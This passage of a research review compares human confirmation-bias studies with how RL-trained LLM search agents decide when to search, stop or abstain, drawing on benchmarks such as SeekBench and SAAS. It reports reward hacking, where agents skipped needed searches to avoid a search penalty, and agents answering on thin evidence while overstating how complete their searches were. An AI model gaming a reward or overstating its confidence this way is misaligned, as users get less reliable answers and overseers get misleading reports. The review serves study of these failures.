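| Issue not tied to them | 0.24 | 61% |
| Low confidence in one's view | 0.45 | 69% |
| High confidence in one's view | 0.23 | 60% |
| Articles from experts | 0.41 | 68% |
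| Articles from novices or peers | 0.00 | 50% |

Hart and colleagues interpret most of this pattern as people defending their views. On this reading, the other side doesn't threaten people who feel sure of their view, or whose opposition is weak. The preference was also stronger among people highly committed to their view. Publication bias is unlikely to explain the average, since the seven groups reported in dissertations and theses showed a larger effect (1.00) than those in journals (0.35).

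How a search is set up also matters, and some of the experiments that Hart and colleagues tabulate resemble the conditions under which agents work. In Jonas and colleagues (2001), the preference for supporting articles was 0.40 when people chose their articles all at once and 1.25 when they chose them one after another, as search agents usually do. Fischer and colleagues (2005) found a slight preference for opposing articles (−0.20) when people could choose as many as they liked and a strong preference for supporting articles (1.00) when there was an upper limit. In a 2008 experiment by Fischer and colleagues, people leaned towards opposing material when the list had two items (−0.39) and towards supporting material when it had ten (0.46). These are single experiments, and other comparisons in the same series came out differently, but they suggest that a test of selective reading in agents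 should vary the search budget and the length of the results list before attributing a preference to the agent itself.

One of Xiao and Yu's measures is whether an agent opens a document that contradicts a planted hypothesis. They cite the meta-analysis as the human precedent for this measure.

### Stopping when the news is good

People can also favour an answer by choosing when to stop looking for evidence. Ditto and Lopez studied this in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). The website Decision Science News quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's account of one of their experiments, in which participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering. Participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going in the hope of finding something nice to say.

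In another experiment, participants tested their own saliva for a supposed enzyme deficiency with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Some believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The people with the bad result waited longer before accepting that the test was finished, and more of them repeated it. Both groups saw the same unchanged strip, so the difference must have come from what they thought it meant.

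People who repeat a medical test more often after a bad result than after a good one may be acting reasonably. Suppose someone thinks they have a 1% chance of having a rare deficiency, and takes a test that is right 90% of the time. After a bad result the chance is still only about 8%, so a second test makes sense. After a good result it is about 0.1%, so a second test would be a waste of time. A careful person with no preferred answer would therefore show some of the same asymmetry.

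This complicates any test of early stopping in agents. The agent in the earlier example gives town A a probability of 0.7 and runs a check that is right 90% of the time. If the result supports A, a second such check would add nothing to the agent's expected accuracy, but if it points to town B, a second check would add 0.11. Even an ideal agent would therefore search more after unwelcome evidence than after welcome evidence. To show a bias, a researcher would have to find that the agent stopped after supporting evidence when more searching was still worthwhile, or continued after opposing evidence when it was not.

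### How a belief gets into the query

Both experiments by Ditto and Lopez gave participants the evidence. People who use a search engine have to write a query to find it, and what they already believe can shape how they word that query. Someone who suspects coffee is unhealthy might search for "coffee dangers", while someone who hopes it is healthy might search for "coffee benefits". A search engine that returns the most relevant pages for each query will give the two people different evidence.

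*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with nearly 10,000 participants. Fourteen of the studies were preregistered (the researchers recorded their plans in advance). People's prior beliefs influenced their search terms, and the narrow results limited how far they changed their minds. The effect extended to choices with real consequences. It arose even when people were not trying to confirm their views, according to PsyPost's news report *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble*.

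People can end up with one-sided evidence when they search for what they have in mind and the search engine returns results that match the query. An AI agent that writes a query around its current answer could gather one-sided evidence in the same way, even if it has no tendency to avoid counter-evidence.

Leung and Urminsky also tried to reduce the effect. In two studies, they prompted users to correct for their narrow searches, with limited success. This correction is hard because users must estimate what was on pages they never saw. In two further studies, they built their own search engine and AI chatbot and found that broader results encouraged people to update their beliefs. But updating doesn't always make beliefs more accurate, since broad results that give equal space to a bad argument could move someone away from a correct belief.

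These results suggest testing agents by running the same model with different search tools and changing nothing else. If broader search results removed most of the one-sidedness, the problem would lie largely in the combination of query and search engine.

### Does a reason to be right reduce the bias?

An outcome reward depends on whether an agent's answer is right, so the closest human evidence concerns people who have a reason to be right. *The case for motivated reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals, which are wishes to reach a particular conclusion. People with accuracy goals put in more effort, attend to relevant information more carefully and use the methods they consider most appropriate. People with directional goals use the methods most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

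On average, higher stakes did not make people read more evenly. Hart and colleagues report a preference for supporting material of 0.39 when the issue could affect the participants' own lives and 0.35 when it could not. The direction of the effect differed between individual experiments. Lowe and Steiner (1968) asked participants to choose between potential dates. Among those who could not reverse their choice, the preference was 0.28 if they would not go on the date and −0.53 if they would. In Rosen's (1961) study of a choice between types of exam, the preference for supporting material was stronger when the stakes were higher.

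Lundgren and Prislin (1998) varied people's motives. In their first experiment, the preference for material supporting one's own view was 0.42 among people with a motive to defend their view, −0.18 among people with a motive to be accurate and −0.26 among people with no special motive. The accuracy group therefore chose what to read much as the group with no special motive did. In their second experiment, people with both motives showed a preference of 1.24, so the motive to be accurate did not cancel out the motive to defend their view.

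Usefulness had a much larger effect than stakes. When supporting material was more useful for the participants' task, the preference for it was 0.54, and when opposing material was more useful, the preference reversed to −0.39. Hart and colleagues take this as evidence that a desire for accuracy guides what people read. But opposing material was more useful for only 11 of the 300 groups, and nine of those were preparing for a debate or an essay that argued the other side. The other two wanted to make a good impression. A debater reads opposing arguments to answer them, and may have no doubts about their own view. The reversal shows that people will seek out counter-evidence when their task rewards it, but it doesn't show that they will do so to find out whether they are wrong.

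Wason gave his students something closer to an outcome reward by telling them whether their announced rule was correct. Of the 22 who were wrong the first time, ten were right at their second announcement, nine were wrong again and three made no further announcement. The ten who succeeded had an average ratio of 0.50 between the two announcements, compared with 0.19 for the nine who failed, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Some students evidently tested more widely once they knew their answer was wrong, while others kept their idea and changed the wording. Of the 31 sets that students wrote immediately after an incorrect announcement, 16 still fitted the rule Wason had just rejected.

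### Similar behaviour, different causes

Hart and colleagues explain selective exposure partly by the discomfort people feel when evidence contradicts a view they are attached to. Someone who has defended an opinion in public, or who thinks of themselves as a good judge of character, may have a self-image to protect. A search agent has a trained policy, a set of learned tendencies to write one thing rather than another in a given situation. If the policy produces one-sided queries, it could be because such queries happened to accompany high scores, or because the base model learned the pattern from human-written text.

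Even in people, a one-sided search does not show what caused it. People can search narrowly without wanting to be proved right. A student in Wason's experiment had no obvious stake in whether the numbers increased by two, and Klayman and Ha can explain the choice of tests by a rule of thumb that usually works. If the cause is self-protection, the bias should grow when the issue touches a person's values. If it is the search engine, the bias should shrink when the engine returns broader results. If it is an agent's training, the bias should change when developers change only the reward.

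People might be more reluctant to abandon a failed approach if they feel responsible for it. Xiao and Yu tested whether the same is true of agents. They gave each agent a record of ten earlier search steps that had led nowhere, and described the steps either as the agent's own work or as someone else's. They detected no difference between the two descriptions in how often the agents switched to a better strategy. Some models were less likely to switch after seeing the failed steps than after seeing a neutral record of the same length, so agents can persist with a bad approach without defending it as their own. The experiment tested persistence rather than the choice of evidence, and an agent might still defend an answer that it had stated itself.

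People also face a constraint that some agents do not. Kunda argues that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a seemingly reasonable justification for it. A person with a weak case may therefore have to look for evidence, even if they look only for evidence that supports that conclusion. An exact-match reward depends only on the final answer, so an agent trained on it can score just as well without a justification.

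The size of the human effects is also a poor guide to what agents will do. University students made up 84% of the groups in the meta-analysis, and the most common experiment offered two supporting and two opposing items. Many of the issues were political, moral or religious and had no reference answer, whereas most of the questions used to train search agents are factual and rarely involve anyone's values. The closest human figure is probably the effect of 0.24 for issues not tied to values, but it comes largely from people looking back on a decision, while an agent is usually still making one.

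## Do trained agents stop searching too early?

Search agents trained with outcome rewards often answer before they have found enough evidence, but the most direct comparison suggests they do so less often than the base model. If anything, this training makes agents search more. It does not reliably teach them when to search, so the same agent can skip a search it needs on one question and run several useless ones on the next.

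### How SeekBench detects premature answers

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, a benchmark that grades every step of a trajectory. Three experts labelled the steps of 190 trajectories. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, then applied the same labels to the 283,950 steps of 28,493 trajectories. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.811 among the experts and 0.731 between the model and the experts.

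Shao and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with four agents trained by reinforcement learning, and with the same base model given a few worked examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting). They took questions from seven public collections and removed those that agents could answer without searching, so model memory should explain few of the correct answers.

For the results of each search, the grader decides whether they are clear (*C* = 1, otherwise 0) and whether they are sufficient (*Q* = 1, otherwise 0). The evidence state is

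*E* = *C* + *Q*

so evidence is poor at 0, partial at 1 and good at 2. An answer is premature if the evidence never reached 2 at any point in the trajectory. The opposite failure is a trajectory that reached good evidence but ended without an answer.

| Agent | Premature answer | No answer despite good evidence | Calibration error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 | 33.5 |
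| Few-shot prompting | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 | 36.0 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 | 36.0 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 | 38.3 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 | 39.8 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 | 39.3 |

For the trained agents as a group, premature answers fell to 35.3% and missing answers rose to 8.5%. Few-shot prompting without any training achieved more than two fifths of the fall in premature answers. Most of the rise in missing answers comes from Search-R1, since the other three agents stayed below 5%. Search-R1 may have left some questions unanswered because it ran out of turns. Its missing answers also help explain its low rate of premature answers, because an unanswered question can't count as a premature answer.

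When the trained agents answered prematurely, without supporting evidence, they were right 8.4% of the time, compared with 31.6% when they had good evidence. Easy questions probably contribute to this gap, since good evidence is easier to find for them.

### Why the calibration error barely moved

Premature answers fell by almost half, yet the calibration error fell only from 0.329 to 0.309. This measure compares an agent with an ideal one that answers whenever the evidence is good and never otherwise. For each trajectory it is

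CE = Σ P(*E* = *k*) × |P(answer | *E* = *k*) − ideal(*k*)|

where the sum runs over the three evidence states and ideal(*k*) is 1 for good evidence and 0 for the others.

Suppose an agent's evidence over four turns is poor, partial, good and good, and it answers on the fourth. Half of its turns had good evidence and it kept searching on half of those, so its error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An agent with poor, poor, partial and partial evidence that also answers on the fourth turn has the same error. The formula penalises one extra check as heavily as an unsupported answer. Because the extra check may be worthwhile and the unsupported answer is usually wrong, the separate rates in the table are more informative.

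Those rates can miss premature answers, because the grader judges whether results are sufficient for the query that produced them and isn't given the original question. In the fragrance example, the query "Curious fragrance information" returned a passage naming Britney Spears. That passage is good evidence for the query, but it doesn't say where she was born. If the agent had then guessed her birthplace, SeekBench would not have counted the answer as premature.

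An agent that splits a question into small, easy queries will reach "good" evidence sooner than one that searches for the whole question at once. If training teaches agents to split questions, some of the fall from 63.1% to 35.3% could come from how they word their queries. The true rate of premature answers is probably higher than 35.3% on questions that need several facts.

### Is the figure 35.3% or 76.5%?

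An appendix to the same paper states that trained agents answered too early in 76.5% of trajectories. Shao and colleagues do not explain how this figure relates to the 35.3% in their main results, and the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* gives neither number. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of software documentation, cites the 76.5% figure.

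The two figures probably have different denominators. The 35.3% is a share of all trajectories. The 76.5% accompanies a graph of answer timing that separates trajectories with good evidence from those without it, so it may be the share of trajectories without good evidence that still ended in an answer. Both figures could then be right if about 46% of all trajectories never reached good evidence (0.353 / 0.765).

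That would fit the incentive to guess when correct answers are rewarded, but this interpretation is conjecture. The 35.3% is the safer figure to cite because it is explicitly defined and the base model has a figure with the same definition.

### Answers improve more than reasoning

SeekBench also measures groundedness, the degree to which reasoning steps are supported by retrieved text. Few-shot prompting had the highest average at 0.27, ahead of every trained agent. Search-R1 scored only 0.08, despite having the second-highest F1.

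These averages probably understate how well the agents reasoned, because of the grading rules. A step counts as grounded only if the retrieved text supports every factual claim in it. A step that contains a plan but no factual claim, such as "I need to find the singer's birthplace", counts as ungrounded even if the plan is sensible. All agents scored below 0.2 on planning steps, while Search-R1 scored 0.63 and ASearcher 0.56 on steps that combine what the agent has found.

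Even so, the difference between prompting and training is hard to attribute to the rules alone. As evidence improved from partial to good, groundedness rose from 0.49 to 0.64 for the base model and the few-shot version, but only from 0.10 to 0.14 for Search-R1. Agents aren't rewarded for writing reasoning that a reader could check against their sources.

Shao and colleagues also gave one agent's complete search record to another agent, which wrote an answer without searching again. When trained agents answered from the base model's records, their F1 scores were on average 2.42 points higher than the base model's own. The base model had evidently found material that it failed to use, so some of the benefit of training comes from reading results better.

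Another measure tracks how agents recover from poor results. Refining a query or following up on a result led to good evidence fastest, while repeating a query helped very little. Among the trained agents, ASearcher recovered most often and DeepResearcher least often. The measure also counts a trajectory as recovered if its final answer is correct, so it partly repeats the accuracy ranking.

### One agent can search too much and too little

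Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, measured both needless searches and needed searches that agents skipped. They studied Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, another agent trained by reinforcement learning, using the versions built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They tested both agents on four datasets of questions that each require several facts to answer.

To find needless searches, they stopped each trajectory just before a search and told the agent to answer that query from its own knowledge and the text so far. The search counted as needless if this answer matched the one the agent gave after searching. To find missing searches, they compared the agent's answers at steps where it did not search with answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model. A mismatch counted as a missing search.

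| | R1-Searcher | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Needless searches, as a share of steps with a search | 20.2% | 27.7% |
| Errors, as a share of steps without a search | 63% | 33.98% |

The rates of needless and missing searches can both be high because they describe different steps. An agent can look up a fact it could have recalled correctly, then rely on a false memory at the next step. Wu and colleagues attribute both errors to the model's poor ability to judge what it can recall correctly. If an agent can't tell a reliable memory from an unreliable one, making it search more will reduce missing searches but add needless ones.

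In one of their examples, the question is which country the football club Sul América Esporte Clube is in. An agent trained with the ordinary reward reasoned without searching that the club was probably Brazilian, but never gave a definite answer. In a case from SeekBench, the agent ReSearch had to say who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. It retrieved a passage saying that Jack Dee won the first series in 2001, then searched again to clarify which series the question meant. The agent had good reason to check, because the programme only moved to Channel 5 in 2011, but Shao and colleagues call the extra searches unnecessary.

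Wu and colleagues' test has a similar problem with useful checks. In the earlier two-town example, the check that raises expected accuracy from 70% to 90% has a 66% chance of pointing to town A, which would leave the answer unchanged. The test would therefore label this check needless about two times in three. The rate of missing searches is also too high if some of the errors come from the agent misreading evidence it already had, since another search might not fix those.

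Each question in MuSiQue has a known number of reasoning steps, which can be compared with the number of searches an agent runs. Search-R1 ran more searches than steps on 51.2% of questions, compared with 10.6% for R1-Searcher. R1-Searcher ran fewer searches than steps on 21.8%, compared with 8.8% for Search-R1. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning from the same model family can therefore differ in whether they tend to search too much or too little.

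The extra searches were not associated with better answers. Search-R1 correctly answered about 17% of the MuSiQue questions where it ran more searches than the question had steps, and 31% of those where the two numbers matched. The most likely explanation is that agents keep searching when they can't find what they need, so some searches that look excessive are attempts to recover from a bad result.

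Wu and colleagues tried to reduce both errors by changing the reward. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 only if the model had given every token of its search queries a probability above 0.4. In a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model, needless searches fell slightly, from 21.10% to 19.89%, and errors in steps without a search fell from 42.04% to 34.71%. Average exact match rose from 0.309 to 0.344. The reward worked only as a second stage of training; a model trained with it from the start did not learn to search effectively.

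### What happens when searches carry a penalty?

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked needless searching during training with an outcome reward. By step 50, almost every attempt included a search. The share of searches made after the agent had sufficient evidence kept rising and approached 50%, so stopping the search too early was not the main problem in this run. Searching often helped and rarely hurt, and the reward did not penalize it, so the agent had little reason to search less.

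Tang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every search. The agent searched less, but it became less accurate than with the outcome reward alone, and training collapsed at around step 250. They attribute the fall in accuracy mainly to the agent avoiding searches it needed as well as those it didn't. This is reward hacking, because the agent avoided the penalty without learning which searches were useless.

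A fixed penalty also doesn't adjust as the model's abilities change, so one that suits the model early in training may be wrong later. The share of training questions that the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

The SAAS method adjusts the penalty to the question and to the current model. The model attempts each question several times with search and several times without it. The attempts then determine the penalty:

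- If at least two attempts without search are correct, the question counts as one that needs no search, and a correct attempt loses α for each search it runs.
- If none of the attempts without search is correct but some with search are, a correct attempt loses α only for searches beyond the number used by the shortest successful attempt.
- In all other cases, searches carry no penalty.

The penalty applies only to attempts whose answer is fully correct, so an agent can't gain by searching less and answering wrongly. If the shortest successful attempt used two searches, a correct attempt with four earns 1 − 2α, while a wrong attempt earns only any partial credit for its answer. Training starts without the penalty and adds it only when accuracy stops improving.

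The results for 7-billion-parameter models, averaged over seven sets of questions, include HiPRAG, a method that rewards individual search steps:

| | Search-R1 | HiPRAG | SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.9% | 49.8% | 48.7% |
| Searches per question | 1.25 | 2.19 | 0.97 |
| Searches after sufficient evidence | 18.9% | 19.5% | 6.3% |
| Searched although memory was enough | 82.8% | 100.0% | 45.9% |

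SAAS nearly matched HiPRAG's accuracy with fewer than half the searches. The order of training mattered. When Tang and colleagues applied the penalty from the start to a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy dropped from 45.8% to 40.9%, while searches fell only from 1.13 to 0.95 per question. When they used the base model to judge which questions needed a search and never updated those judgements, accuracy was 42.8%.

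SAAS may still suppress useful searches. On Natural Questions, its 7-billion-parameter model reached 47.8% with 0.74 searches per question, while HiPRAG reached 56.0% with 1.96. The methods differ in other ways, but skipping some useful searches would be expected to produce this pattern.

SAAS's rules could also discourage careful checking. A model that answers correctly from memory twice in several attempts may still be unreliable on that question, and a search might make it much more likely to be right. On questions that do need a search, the shortest successful attempt might have been a lucky guess after one query. Every attempt that went on to verify the answer would then lose part of its reward. A good stopping rule weighs the time and computation a search takes against its expected benefit, whereas SAAS uses the shortest successful attempt to estimate how much evidence is enough.

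### More searching does not teach an agent to abstain

An agent that has searched without success can search again, guess or abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested how search affects this choice. Half of its nearly 1,200 questions have no definite answer. Some are about the future, some rest on a false premise, and some are ambiguous, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

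As the limit on searches for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions improved sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven. It correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions steadily less often. An agent that keeps finding pages related to an unanswerable question may mistake them for an answer.

Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average. The harm was modest for most models, but failed searches did not lead any model to abstain much more often.

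Models abstained more often when the retrieved text indicated that the question had no answer. Replacing Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages raised the average computation per correct response by a factor of 3.6, which Xie and colleagues attribute to additional searching.

### Can a reward for abstaining help?

A small fixed reward for abstaining can make an agent refuse nearly everything, as Zhang and colleagues found. Their own method sets the reward separately for each question:

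- a correct answer earns 1
- a wrong answer earns 0
- abstaining earns 1 − *p*^γ, minus an adjustment

Here *p* is the share of attempts at that question that an earlier version of the agent got right, with a minimum of 0.05. The exponent γ, which Zhang and colleagues call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1, and lower values make abstaining less attractive. The adjustment reduces the reward when the agent abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions and raises it when the agent abstains too rarely.

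Ignoring the adjustment, the agent should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds the reward for abstaining. With γ = 0.2, that reward is about 0.13 for a question the earlier agent got right half the time, so the agent should abstain only if it is less than about 13% sure after searching. For a question with *p* = 0.05, the reward is about 0.45, so the agent should answer only if it is more than about 45% sure.

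Zhang and colleagues tested this on the model that had first learned to search by imitation. The percentages below are shares of all questions, except precision, which is the share of attempted answers that were right. The shares of wrong answers can be calculated from the other figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 55.9% |
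| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 64.9% |
| Set per question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 66.2% |

The reward set per question raised precision by 10.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. It removed nearly seven wrong answers for every correct one lost, compared with two to three under the fixed reward. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the user, since someone who checks every answer may prefer to see a doubtful guess.

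Without the imitation stage, the method avoided the collapse into constant refusal. Precision rose from 50.0% to 59.1%, but accuracy fell from 49.3% to 45.9%. The training also rewarded the agent for citing documents that support the answer, so an agent trained with the abstention reward alone might behave differently.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training set was much less reliable. When they made up 30% of the questions, a model trained without the imitation stage refused 52.2% of test questions, while a model trained with it refused 1.8%. Evidently, including unanswerable questions isn't enough to teach agents to judge evidence.

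Abstention training can reduce unsupported answers without making agents search longer. An agent could abstain after a cursory search, so Zhang and colleagues used the courage factor to lower the reward for abstaining. To answer hard questions instead of refusing them, an agent needs to recognise what its search has missed.

### Do agents know how much they have missed?

Deciding when to stop is harder for open-ended research than for a question with one short answer. An agent that finds ten studies supporting a treatment may conclude that scientists agree because it missed the studies that found no benefit. Its report could then mislead the reader even if it describes every cited source accurately.

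*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how completely an agent searches. It uses 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine learning research, which cover their topics broadly. The agent sees only a document's abstract or introduction and writes queries to find the remaining passages. Each query retrieves every passage that is similar enough to it in meaning, according to a numerical score. Completeness is the share of passages the agent finds within a fixed number of queries.

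The best agents found 42.5% of the passages on Wikipedia and 29.2% in the surveys. The model did worse with its full search history than with a list, without repeats, of the passages found so far. With the full history, for example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b found 30.2% of the Wikipedia passages instead of 42.5%. A long record of old queries and duplicate results may make it harder for the model to notice what is missing.

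Failing to notice gaps can't be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues also showed models the structure of the article with each missing passage marked. Even then, the best model found only 57.6% of the passages on Wikipedia. The models still had to write queries that matched passages they had never seen, and some passages may have been hard to retrieve with any natural query.

The models also estimated how complete their own searches were. Curation Labs, the two lead authors' company, says in a post about the study that the best systems missed more than half of what mattered and "reported high confidence anyway". The paper reports more mixed results. The models' errors differed, and larger reasoning models needed the least correction.

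Kim and colleagues correct these estimates with conformal prediction, a method that adds a margin based on past errors. They compare a model's estimates with the true completeness on a set of test cases and choose a margin wide enough to cover 90% of the errors. If a model estimates 80% and the margin is 25 points, a cautious user would assume it has found at least 55%. A user who wants at least 70% would let it keep searching.

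The corrected ranges contained the true value about 90% of the time for every model. This does not show that the models estimated accurately what they had missed, because a wide enough margin can cover the errors of even a very poor estimator. The width of the margin matters more, because a model that needs 40 points of margin gives the user little help in deciding when to stop. The method also depends on test cases that resemble the real task, which are hard to build for the open web because the full set of relevant sources is usually unknown.

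### Newer agents still stop at plausible answers

Most of the agents in these training experiments have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The documentation benchmark by Liu, Silva and colleagues tests much stronger agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent receives a software project and either a code change or a reported gap in the documentation. It must decide whether the documentation needs an update and, if so, write it. The agents search the project files and have no web access.

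An audit of 1,267 submissions found that in 33.1%, the agent failed to inspect decisive evidence and relied on a plausible assumption instead. In 30.1%, the agent stopped searching after it found the first suitable page to edit, although the change also affected other pages. A submission could have both faults. One agent wrote that a new default in the software Helm applied to both installations and upgrades, but releases created with the previous version kept the old setting.

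The audit found no clear relationship between the causes of failure and trajectory length, and the agents put hardly any more effort into difficult tasks than into easy ones. An agent could settle on an interpretation after a brief look and still spend a long time writing and revising, so counting tokens or turns would miss this kind of premature stopping.

Liu, Silva and colleagues suggest that coarse training rewards may be part of the reason agents stop searching too early. But they did not compare the same model before and after outcome training, so the habit could come from the base model, the reward or the way the software presents the task.

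## Do agents search to confirm what they already think?

Search agents often start with their own guess and look for pages that support it. This is confirmatory search only if the pages would seem to support the guess whether or not it is true. Recent experiments show that agents rely heavily on what they remember, but not that they avoid or dismiss evidence against their guesses. Clearer signs of one-sided testing come from a number game played without a search engine.

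### How much do agents already know?

BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions, is a standard test of search agents. Each question gives obscure clues to a short answer, such as the name of a school that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study by Fan and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, examines whether agents find such answers by searching or only verify what they remember.

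Fan and colleagues first tested six models without any tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the lowest of the six, answered 20.4%. With tools, the two models reached 73.0% and 69.8%. These figures are higher than single-attempt accuracy would be, because a question counts as solved if any of four attempts is right.

The second experiment used BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs 830 of the questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Fan and colleagues removed from the search index every document that human annotators had labelled as containing or supporting an answer. This left irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The models could still search, but could no longer find support for the correct answer. Average accuracy was 26.1% without tools and 6.2% with this index. Kimi-K2.6 scored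 lowest, with 2.3% compared with 25.5% without tools. MiniMax M2.5 dropped to 8.0%.

Fan and colleagues call this pattern "intrinsic knowledge dependence". In their account, agents guess from memory, search mainly to confirm the guess, and struggle to proceed when they find no confirmation.

### Giving up a correct answer

The fall to 6.2% does not look like confirmation bias in the usual sense. If the agents had stuck to their guesses, they would have kept the correct ones when the search found nothing, and their accuracy would have stayed near 26%. Instead, they either dropped most of the correct guesses or never made them.

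Dropping an answer can be reasonable in this situation. Suppose an agent estimates that its guess has a 50% chance of being right, and that a search will find support 80% of the time if the guess is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. If the search finds no support, the agent should lower its estimate to 20%, since it cannot know that someone has removed the documents. If the only goal is to maximise correct answers, the agent should still offer the guess when it has nothing better, but many users would rather hear that the search failed.

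The instructions also differed between the two conditions. Without tools, the models were told to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. Under the default search prompt, they were told to avoid unsupported speculation and to answer once they had enough information. Some of the lost answers may therefore be abstentions that followed the instructions. Fan and colleagues report accuracy for the blocked index, but do not report abstentions and wrong answers separately.

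Unhelpful documents can make a model abstain even when it does no searching. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) took BrowseComp-Plus questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory and asked them again without search tools. They supplied no documents in some conditions, and documents on the topic that did not contain the answer in others.

| Model | Abstained, no documents | Abstained, unhelpful documents |
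|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 2.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemma | 8.5% | 57.8% |
| gpt-oss | 29.0% | 31.9% |
| Nemotron | 1.5% | 0.6% |

The comparison is imperfect because every condition without documents included a suggested answer, while one of the four conditions with unhelpful documents did not. That difference can't explain the whole rise in abstention. Even if Qwen3.5 always abstained when it saw documents without a suggestion, it must have abstained about 22% of the time in the other three conditions. Fan and colleagues tested none of these four models, but abstention could plausibly account for part of their result.

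The hard negatives are another possible cause, since they may have led agents to wrong answers. In *DeepStress* (2026), a simulated search engine returned only false information about the fact in question. Agents still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly, but their accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell almost to zero. False documents apparently reduce accuracy less when the model can answer reliably without searching. To separate the effect of missing support from that of misleading documents, an experimenter would need to remove the hard negatives too and use the same instructions in both conditions.

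### Where do the queries come from?

Fan and colleagues also traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. They call a query model-originated if the information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. For every model, more than half of the queries were model-originated. The share exceeded 60% in later rounds. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* gives a figure of 70% to 80% late in a search, based on the study's chart.

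In the fragrance example, "Britney Spears birthplace" would be retrieval-originated, because the model took the name from a passage. "Beyoncé birthplace" would be both model-originated and confirmatory. But a model-originated query can also be a good test. For example, a model could ask "Which singer launched Curious?" without drawing on any search result. A query that repeats a clue from the question is not clearly retrieval-originated or model-originated.

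The rise in later rounds could also happen without agents trying to confirm what they already think. Searches often run long because the earlier queries failed, and an agent that has found nothing useful to follow up has to come up with new ideas itself.

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of more than 14 million real search requests, uses a measure that requires no judgement about key information. It takes the words that are new in each query and calculates

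share adopted = (new words that appear in earlier results) / (all new words)

When the agent moves from the query "Curious fragrance information" to "Britney Spears birthplace", three words are new. If the passage contains the name but not the word "birthplace", the share of new words found in the passage is two thirds. This measure can overstate how much the evidence guides the search, because the name would count as adopted from the passage even if the agent already suspected Britney Spears before its first query.

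Agents also appeared to ignore most of the supporting evidence they found. Fan and colleagues counted evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The share used ranged from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. However, BrowseComp-Plus has about six supporting documents per question, so an agent could use one, ignore the rest and still answer correctly. A low rate therefore does not mean the evidence had no effect on the answer.

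### When is it sensible to guess first?

Checking a guess can be the cheapest way to find an answer. Suppose that checking takes two searches and that working out the answer from the clues takes 20. If the guess is right with probability *p*, an agent that checks it first expects to need

2 + (1 − *p*) × 20

searches, compared with 20 if it ignores the guess. Checking first is cheaper whenever *p* is above 10%. The saving is real only if the check can reveal a wrong guess, and if the agent then moves on.

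Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, provide evidence that agents do need the documents. They ran six open models, including three that Fan and colleagues also tested, on BrowseComp-Plus with the index intact. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document sufficient to derive the answer and others did not. Agents that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not.

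The 2.2% may be compatible with the finding that models can answer more than a fifth of these questions from memory. The second figure is higher partly because models were told to guess and got credit if any of four attempts was right. Memory also affects which documents an agent finds. An agent that suspects the right answer can search for it by name and retrieve the document, which puts it in the group that was right 73.8% of the time. Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate skill in writing queries from the effect of prior knowledge. On this reading, agents often guess from memory but leave few correct guesses unverified when the documents are available.

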